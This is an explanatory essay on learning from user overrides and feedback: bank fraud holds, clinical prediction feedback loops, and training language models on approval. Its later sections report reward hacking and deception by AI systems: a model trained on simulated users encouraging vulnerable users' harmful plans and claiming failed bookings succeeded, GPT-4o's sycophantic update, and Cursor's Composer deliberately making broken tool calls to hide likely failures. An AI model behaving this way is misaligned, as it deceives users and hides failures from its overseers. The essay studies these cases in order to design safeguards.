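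In the last row, silence is stronger evidence than a report, because almost every victim would have complained. In general, if *q* and *f* are again the reporting rates for scams and genuine payments, and *q* is greater than *f*, a report moves the log-odds further than silence when *q* + *f* is less than 1, and silence moves them further when the sum is more than 1.

A developer who kept a discount set under the old refund policy would therefore be discounting the wrong outcome. Without an audit to estimate *q* and *f*, treating silence as a missing outcome is safer than treating it as a success.

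### Evidence and stakes

The potential loss from wrongly trusting an override should not change the label, because it is not evidence of whether a particular payee was genuine. Some people would also discount favourable outcomes because of that loss, since a customer who loses 900 euros to a scammer is much worse off than one who waits a day to pay a builder.

For some standard learning methods, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training the model on the data as they are, then using its probabilities and the costs of each mistake to choose the best decision. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses 20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% of a legitimate one. The bank should then refuse a 100-dollar payment if the chance of fraud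 is above about 15%, and a 900-dollar payment if it is above about 4%. The bank can therefore be right to refuse a large payment that is very probably legitimate, without having to call it fraudulent.

If the bank changes the labels or their weights to reflect costs, it can end up counting those costs twice. Suppose it considers a missed scam five times as bad as a stopped genuine payment, and therefore gives scams five times the weight in training. Payments with a 58% chance of being scams would then get a score of 87%. If the bank also kept the 17% threshold derived from the same costs, it would hold payments with as little as a 4% chance of being scams.

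Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) showed the effect on real medical data in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using records from 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They trained some models on the original data and others on data rebalanced so that half the cases were malignant. Rebalancing did not make the models better at ranking patients by risk, but it made the estimated risks much too high.

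With the original data and a threshold of 50%, the models found only about 30% of the malignant tumours. Lowering the threshold to 19% raised this to around 70%, similar to the effect of rebalancing, while leaving the probabilities accurate. The researchers rebalanced the training data rather than changing individual labels, but the lesson also applies to a bank that adds extra "scam" examples for safety. Later results are slightly more mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) cites a study by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling seemed to improve some models' ranking of patients but often produced models that predicted too many events.

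High stakes can also justify requiring more evidence before loosening a safeguard. Suppose the bank wants to stop holding a certain type of payment. Investigators check 60 randomly chosen cases and find 6 scams, or 10%, which is below the 17% threshold. But the 95% confidence interval extends to about 18%, so the bank might wait. If they check 200 cases and find 20 scams, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval extends only to about 14%, so the bank can remove the hold with more confidence.

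The drawback of this rule is that holds will accumulate if the bank adds them on weak evidence and removes them only on strong evidence. Each new hold also means the bank sees fewer outcomes, because customers leave many of the held payments cancelled. A bank that requires strong evidence to remove a hold should therefore pay for the checks that could provide it.

### Discounting users who know more

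Critics can argue that unequal weights protect the system from correction. Users often override a decision because they have information the system lacks, and a developer who discounts successful overrides may never learn of it. A large enough discount would also give the system a confirmation bias in favour of its own decisions.

Research on learning suggests that this kind of bias is not always harmful. Bergerot and colleagues simulated groups of agents that chose between two options and watched each other's results. Agents that learned three times as much from confirming results as from disconfirming ones gained more reward than unbiased agents in most conditions. The exceptions included very small groups in a setting where one option gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 70%. With a strong enough bias, some groups in such a setting settled on the worse option. Overrides can resemble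 that setting, because an override and the recommendation it replaces may both usually turn out well.

The bias is also riskier when conditions change. In some rounds of Palminteri and colleagues' experiments, the better symbol became the worse one halfway through, and participants with a stronger bias were slower to adapt. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* (2022) also notes that such a bias is less advantageous in less stable environments. Scammers change their methods often, so a bank has little reason to apply a larger discount than the error rates support.

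A discount that matches the error rates still lets users correct the system. Suppose five customers release payments to the same builder and none of them complains. If their silences are independent, the chance that the builder is a fraudster falls from 25% to about 0.4%. But the silences may not be independent. Donors to a fake charity might all stay silent because none of them can see where the money went, in which case five silences are little more evidence than one.

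Favourable outcomes also become more informative if the bank asks for them, and asking gives customers who know more than the bank a way to show it. The bank could ask Ines, for example, once her builder's work is due. If customers were asked whether they got what they paid for, 90% of those with genuine payees might say yes, compared with 20% of scam victims. A "yes" would then be 4.5 times as likely from a customer with a genuine payee, and would lower the chance of a scam from 25% to 7%. An invoice that investigators can verify would lower it further.

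The starting probability should reflect differences between users. If checks show that only 5% of the payments released by a firm's accounts department are scams, the bank should start from 5% rather than 25%. If the firm then doesn't report a payment as a scam, the probability falls to about 2%, assuming the firm reports scams as often as other customers do.

### Letting users train away a safeguard

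Giving favourable outcomes full weight creates the opposite danger. Suppose a bank holds 100 payments to investment firms, customers release them all, and 40 of the firms are frauds. Victims take years to notice, so when the bank retrains its model they have reported only 4 of the frauds, and one customer has wrongly reported a genuine firm.

| How the bank labels the 95 silent releases | Apparent share of scams |
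|---|---|
| Genuine | 5% |
| 12% scam, the average for all released payments | 16% |
| 38% scam, the true share among these 95 | About 40% |

The first two methods put the risk below the bank's 17% threshold, so the bank would stop holding these payments even though 40% of them are scams. The average discount is far too small here because silence about a slow fraud provides almost no evidence. Filtering out doubtful labels, as Shahidi and colleagues did, would probably not help either.

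Once a system has learned to drop a safeguard, its log may contain no evidence that would lead it to restore the safeguard. Singh and colleagues describe a clinic whose staff have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. Their overrides teach the software to recommend fewer referrals, so it misses some patients who need one. When those patients get worse, nothing in the records connects this to the missing recommendation, while override rates are low and the model's estimates look stable. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing some of the suppressed recommendations, and monitoring what the system has stopped recommending as well as what it still recommends.

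Bias in what people experience can make this worse. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) explains that beliefs can fail to converge on the truth when expectations change how something feels and people also learn more from experiences that match them. A customer who expects an investment to do well may read every vague statement from the firm as good news and so stay silent for longer.

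The bank can learn from its random checks of cancelled payments whether it is ignoring users who know more than it does. It can also learn from its checks of silent releases whether users are training the system to drop a safeguard.

### Treating each combination of response and report

Cancelled payments need their own error rates, because a complaint about one means that the customer thinks the payee was genuine. Suppose customers complain about 30 of the 120 genuine payments they left cancelled, and about 12 of the 480 scams because they still believe the scammer. A complaint is then 10 times as likely for a genuine payment as for a scam, while the lack of a complaint is only 1.3 times as likely for a scam as for a genuine payment. The lack of a complaint is therefore weak evidence that the hold was right, and most cancelled payments without one are scams mainly because most cancelled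 payments are scams.

| Response and report | Chance of a scam | Defensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Released, customer reports a scam | 91% | Use as a soft label, and measure false reports again whenever refund rules change |
| Released, no complaint | 12% | Wait until most victims would have noticed, use a soft label suited to the type of payment, and audit a random sample |
| Cancelled, customer says the payee was genuine | 29% | Investigate where possible, since this is rare evidence of a mistaken hold, and otherwise use a soft label |
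| Cancelled, no complaint | 84% | Base the soft label on random checks of cancelled payments, and do not count the cancellation as agreement |

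## Feedback loops in systems that learn from their users

Each update changes which payments the fictitious bank holds, and therefore which customers can override a hold and what they can later report. The weights and corrections described so far ignore this feedback loop because they treat the log as fixed. With the loop, a modest reporting error can keep the policy from ever settling, or cause a mistake that no later data will correct.

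### A hold that comes and goes

Suppose the bank reviews its policy for one class of payment every month. It holds these payments only while it estimates that at least 20% of them are scams, and it takes the estimate directly from the latest month's customer reports. Each month, customers make 1,000 payments like those in the earlier example, of which 580 are scams.

In the first month, the bank holds all 1,000 payments. Customers release 400 and report 66 of those as scams, or 16.5%, so the bank stops holding these payments. In the second month, all 1,000 go through. Customers report 60% of the 580 scams and 2% of the 420 genuine payments, or about 356 payments in total (35.6%). The bank starts holding the payments again, and the third month repeats the first.

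| Month | Policy | Payments sent | Scams among them | Reported share | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold | 400 | 100 | 16.5% | Stop holding |
| 2 | No hold | 1,000 | 580 | 35.6% | Hold |
| 3 | Hold | 400 | 100 | 16.5% | Stop holding |
| 4 | No hold | 1,000 | 580 | 35.6% | Hold |

A 20% threshold suits a bank that considers a missed scam four times as bad as a stopped genuine payment. By that measure, a month with holds does as much harm as 130 missed scams (100 actual missed scams, plus a quarter of the 120 genuine payments that customers left cancelled), and a month without holds does as much harm as 580. Alternating between the two averages 355 a month, so the bank would do far better to hold the payments every month.

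Using all past reports instead of only the latest ones slows the cycle but does not end it. The bank would resume holding payments in month 3 and stop again in month 14. After that, it would drop the hold about once every 12 months, because each month with holds adds 400 payments with a low reported share, gradually lowering the average until it is below 20% again.

Correcting the reports for known error rates gives a scam share of 25%, which is enough to keep the hold. But that share covers only the payments customers released. If customers became better at spotting scams and released only 50 of them, along with the same 300 genuine payments, the share would fall to 14%. The bank would then drop the hold because customers were using it well, even if every report were accurate.

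The example assumes that customers report the same share of scams whether or not the bank has warned them. Without a warning, some victims may never suspect a scam. If customers reported less than about 33% of scams in the months without holds, the reported share would stay below 20% and the hold would never return. Customers might instead report more, because the payments that now go through include those of cautious customers who would have cancelled if warned. The example also keeps the number of scams constant, although scammers would probably attempt more through a channel the bank had stopped guarding.

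The result is worse if the bank asks for outcomes only after an override. Once it stops holding the payments, customers have nothing to override, so the bank asks nobody what happened. Its estimate stays at 16.5%, and 580 scams go through every month. Victims might complain to a branch or the police, but their complaints would not reach the log the system learns from.

### Recommendations that nobody can override

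Singh and colleagues call this the "no-self-correction problem". Two other causes contribute to the problem at the clinic whose software learned to recommend too few cardiology referrals. The clinic's payment contract discourages referrals, so clinicians override recommendations to refer, and the capability weights reinforce this habit because clinicians who share it agree with the model. A clinician can still refer a patient unprompted, but a log of responses to recommendations can't include that referral.

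Singh and colleagues also describe a more welcome reason for overrides to become rare. As recommendations improve, clinicians stop overriding the good ones, and the remaining overrides concentrate on cases where the clinician knows something the system does not. The override rate falls in both cases, so to tell them apart, a developer needs to know how many recommendations of each type the software still shows. If clinicians used to override 60 of 100 referral recommendations a month and now override 2 of 10, the rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. The software may have kept the best recommendations, or it may have dropped many good ones along with the bad.

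When a system adopts its users' overrides, it can also end up with fewer of them to learn from. *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) describes a warehouse experiment by Sun and colleagues in which workers changed the recommended box size in 5.8% of decisions, about three quarters of the time to a larger box. When the software predicted these changes and recommended the larger box from the start, workers switched much less often, and the estimated savings were 2.6 million dollars. The new recommendations may be harder to correct, though, because workers have to switch boxes when goods do not fit but can use a box that is too big without overriding the recommendation.

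Automating routine decisions prevents overrides more directly. *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* (Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg, 2025) studied four years of orders at a large manufacturer of materials handling equipment. Planners had to review the software's recommended orders but, according to Imdahl's earlier slides, changed only 3.5% of them. The company could save time by placing most orders automatically and sending planners only those they are likely to improve. But the model that selects these orders learns from planners' changes, and automated orders give it no new examples.

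The slides give a rule for choosing which orders to send, before any allowance for learning. Let *v* be the value of an improvement, *s* the cost when a planner does not improve the order, and *c* the cost of the planner's time. Rearranged, the rule is to send an order to a planner if the chance of an improvement is above:

(*s* + *c*) / (*v* + *s*).

If an improvement is worth 50 euros, a failure to improve costs 10 euros and the planner's time costs 2 euros, the threshold is 20%. The 2025 paper also accounts for what the model can learn from each decision. One simple way to represent this is to subtract the value of the new example from the cost of a review. If each example is worth 6 euros to later versions of the model, the threshold falls to 10% and planners see more orders.

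Imdahl and colleagues' method automated around 84% of recommendations and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than random automation would have. The models also stayed accurate over time, even though they lost the data from automated orders and conditions changed substantially. Random automation at that rate would keep 16% of the improvements, so if "three times more" means three times as many, the method would keep about 48%. The company would therefore lose about half of the improvements but have to review only one order in six.

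Lowering the threshold sends planners more borderline orders, but they still never see the orders that the model rates least likely to benefit. If planners came to have a good reason to change those orders, the company could find out only by sending them a random sample of those orders.

### Models retrained on outcomes they influenced

A recommendation can also change the outcome itself, even when someone records that outcome perfectly. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records from about 31,000 intensive care stays. Roughly 10% of the patients had died. The simulated loop works as follows:

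1. A model predicts which patients will die.
2. It wrongly predicts death for some patients who would have survived with treatment.
3. Clinicians who trust the prediction give these patients palliative care instead, and they die.
4. The records show that the prediction was right, and developers retrain the model on them.

Suppose a model flags patients it predicts will die even with treatment, and clinicians withhold treatment from every flagged patient, all of whom then die. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die even with treatment. The model correctly flags 70 of them and wrongly flags 180 (20%) of the other 900. The records then show 280 deaths, 180 of which the model's errors caused. Only 70 of the 250 flags (28%) were correct, but all 250 appear correct in the records because every flagged patient died.

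Adam and colleagues compared a model updated every year with one trained on the earliest records and never updated. The updated model did much better without the feedback loop, but worse with it. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, could fail to show the problem. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In one test, it stayed stable while the rate of false alarms kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order but flagged more and more of them.

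When simulated clinicians sometimes overrode the prediction with their own judgment, fewer false alarms ended in death, and the false alarm rate grew more slowly. This gives developers another reason to worry about users who accept recommendations without examining them. These users not only add weak evidence to the log but also let the system's mistakes become labels it later learns from.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, found that the usual methods for finding wrong labels worked poorly on errors of this kind. In a set of credit data, none of three methods did better than chance. A method that looks for labels to which the model gives a low probability is likely to miss these errors, because they agree with the model's predictions. More flexible models also deteriorated faster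 when the initial false alarm rate was high, since they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

Frequent updates did extra damage when developers discarded old data, but made little difference when they kept a large set of records from before the model was in use. The bank's monthly review has a similar weakness, because a policy based only on the latest reports reverses every month. But keeping old records has a drawback if patients or treatments have changed since.

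These simulations model a worst case in which clinicians follow false alarms and the patients then die. Later work has focused more on the opposite loop, in which a correct warning prevents the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If clinicians give fluids and drugs in time, the pressure may not fall, and the model then appears to have overestimated the risk.

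Retraining can then undo the benefit. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk without a warning and 45% with one, and the software gives warnings when the estimated risk is above 47%. A model retrained on patients who received warnings estimates their risk at 45%, which is below the threshold, so the warnings stop. The risk returns to 50%, and a later update restarts the warnings, just as the bank's hold comes and goes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that replacing a score that already influences what people do can leave the new score miscalibrated.

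Evidence from a hospital suggests that a single update may do little damage. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since October 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts, 34 of which clinicians disagreed with, and used what they learned to simulate retraining. Each simulated update changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. These results come from a conference poster, which gives few details.

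Colacci and colleagues suggest that, before retraining a model, developers remove patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. In the 2020 simulations, where the errors were in the opposite direction, the best approach was to remove every patient the model had flagged. Both approaches have drawbacks. The first, for example, also removes false alarms, which developers need in order to make the alerts more precise.

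A model's predictions can also affect the data used to train later models. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this problem with a score used in Scotland. Family doctors could see the previous version and might have acted on it, so a new version may learn from patients whose care the old one had changed. HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools* reports a simulation study that raised the same concern about hospital records generally.

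Accuracy after release is therefore a poor guide to whether a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate and still harm patients. For example, if a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the prediction causes the death, the prediction will appear accurate. The paper also finds that a drop in a model's ability to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients may be a sign that the model is helping. A developer who automatically retrained the model to restore its accuracy could reverse an improvement in care.

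### Training on simulated users' approval

The loops described so far require only that decisions affect data. When a developer rewards a model for good feedback, training also favours any behaviour that produces such feedback, whether or not it helps the user. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of repeatedly training a language model on user feedback in four settings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. Each round of training made responses with very good ratings more likely and those with very bad ratings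 less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

| Setting | Why users gave good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like therapy | They wanted support for a harmful plan | Encourage the plan |
| Booking a trip | They could not see that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | Those who took the action enjoyed it at first | Leave out the dangers |
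| Political questions | They liked agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Versions of another model, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

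A calculation with invented ratings shows why training would favour this. Suppose most users give good advice an average rating of 0.9 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the vulnerable 2% give good advice 0.2 and harmful encouragement 0.9. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.886, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.116. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 0.9. The gain of 0.014 would look tiny on a dashboard, but training can still reinforce the behaviour behind it because the model can distinguish the conversations that produce the gain.

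Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the model remained harmful in the therapy setting even when these made up as much as 75% of the data. They then used another language model to filter out harmful conversations, which often helped. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

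Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed little change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not make the model much less harmful to vulnerable users. A test cannot measure how a model treats vulnerable users unless it includes them.

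Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful behaviour. They acknowledge that their setup for risky actions is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do if some users give this kind of feedback, but not how many real users would. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince people that wrong answers were right.

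### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder form of the problem appeared among real users of ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

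The update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer gets the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal, but that signal no longer has enough weight to decide the result.

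Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please users would likely do well on all of these. The test and the training signal shared this weakness, so testing more users would have made the result more precise but no more informative about sycophancy.

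OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

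This case supports Williams and colleagues' concern that approval can reward harmful behaviour and that ordinary evaluations can miss it. It does not show that the model had learned to identify vulnerable users, and OpenAI reports no such finding.

### Composer's broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Cursor, which makes the Tab feature described earlier, later trained its coding agent, Composer, on real users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The training cycle is similar to Tab's. Before each release, Cursor runs tests to make sure the new version is not significantly worse.

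In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or the uncertainty in these figures. The first two measures depend on users' behaviour, so if the reward uses similar signals, these measures share the weakness of OpenAI's test.

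Training also produced two forms of reward hacking. One involved the tools Composer uses, for example to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then never received a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe these broken calls as deliberate.

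The rewards that Jain used to illustrate Tab show why an agent might make a broken call instead of attempting a hard task. If success earns 0.75 and failure earns −0.25, a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15. A broken call earns nothing, because the example is discarded, so it is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Under the same illustrative rewards, a broken call would then earn −0.25, and the agent would do better to attempt the task.

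This is a more serious form of the selective labels problem, because the model was trained to make the decision that hid its failures. A developer can create the same incentive by dropping incomplete or invalid records during routine data cleaning.

The second problem was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Cursor wanted Composer to ask such questions when a request was unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if they had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

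### Do real users make gaming easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that the hacking is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw gets a higher score. Real users want to get their work done and object when it goes badly, so each attempt to exploit the reward in effect produces a report of the flaw.

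The argument depends on whether users can see the failure and dislike it. A programmer soon notices code that does not run or an agent that keeps asking questions, but may miss a security flaw. Baumann and colleagues found more new vulnerabilities per line in sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code. Part of the problem with GPT-4o was that users liked the answers. A person who is flattered about a bad decision may give the answer a thumbs-up and have no reason to complain until much later, if at all.

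Cursor's examples give its argument only limited support. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the excess of clarifying questions through monitoring, and they do not say that users reported either problem. They also argue, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but both problems arose because it did not.

OpenAI's experience is still partly consistent with Cursor's claim. User feedback helped reveal the problem within days of the full release, after the smaller test had missed it. Real use can expose failures that simulations miss, but some users may already have acted on bad advice by then. Cursor's fast cycle has a similar trade-off, since the company can fix a bad version within hours but can also train on that version's effects several times in a day.

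Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback would help if users could check the result, but if the work is too long or technical for them to review, they may judge it by the agent's own summary. Training could then reward a convincing summary of poor work.

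### Matching safeguards to loops

Because these loops work in different ways, a safeguard that stops one may have no effect on another.

| Safeguard | Loop it helps to break |
|---|---|
| Random checks that continue under every policy | Decisions determine which outcomes the developer sees |
| A frozen comparison model | Each version learns from labels that earlier versions influenced |
| Monitoring of what the system no longer recommends | Dropped recommendations produce no overrides |
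| Evaluation that does not use user feedback | The model learns to win approval, and approval is also the test |

Random checks would stop the bank from repeatedly dropping and reinstating the hold. If investigators check 100 of the 1,000 payments each month, chosen at random before customers decide which to release, about 58 will be scams. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 48% to 68%, is far above the 20% threshold, so the bank would keep the hold whatever customers reported. The checks have to continue even if the bank drops the hold, because a system that relies on overrides then stops receiving data.

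Hospitals cannot use the same method when a recommendation changes the outcome, because no one can establish whether a patient who received palliative care would have survived with treatment. Randomly varying the predictions would provide evidence, but Adam and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinicians would not accept this, since two similar patients might get different predictions. In a 2022 paper, they suggested asking clinicians for their opinion of randomly selected patients before and immediately after they see the prediction. Developers could then leave out cases where the prediction seems unreliable. Comparing the two opinions measures the model's influence on clinicians, but does not show what would have happened to the patient.

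A frozen model gives developers a reference point that later feedback cannot change. They can run it in the background on new cases and compare its recommendations with the current version's. The ordinary log is not a reliable way to decide which version is better. In the intensive care example, a model that learned the 180 wrong labels would appear more accurate than a frozen one that disagreed with them. The comparison needs cases with independently checked outcomes, and even then the frozen model will fall behind as conditions change. Keeping a frozen model also lets developers return to it quickly, as OpenAI did with the earlier GPT-4o.

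Testing a model in the background before release does not replace this comparison. In a hospital's silent trial, a model makes predictions that clinicians cannot see. The trial can show how accurate the model is on current patients, but according to the 2022 paper, it cannot detect the feedback loop because hidden predictions do not affect care.

A developer can find dropped recommendations by running each new version on the same past cases and counting how often it makes each type of recommendation. If the old version recommended a cardiology referral for 60 of 1,000 patients and the new one does so for 20, a specialist can review the 40 or more cases where the recommendation disappeared. Cursor's monitoring of how often Composer edited code also measured what the agent had stopped doing. A developer cannot tell from counts alone whether a change is good, because the new version may have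 been right to drop a recommendation.

For models that learn from approval, the evaluation has to measure something that approval does not. A developer could check whether an assistant tells users about a failed booking, or whether it gives the same safety advice to confident and dependent users. Williams and colleagues' results suggest drawing these tests from the situations the model was trained on, since general benchmarks missed behaviour that appeared only with certain users. The results also suggest keeping some tests out of training. When the researchers used a filter to select training data, the model learned a form of manipulation that the filter did not detect, and a developer who used the same filter for the final evaluation would have missed it too.
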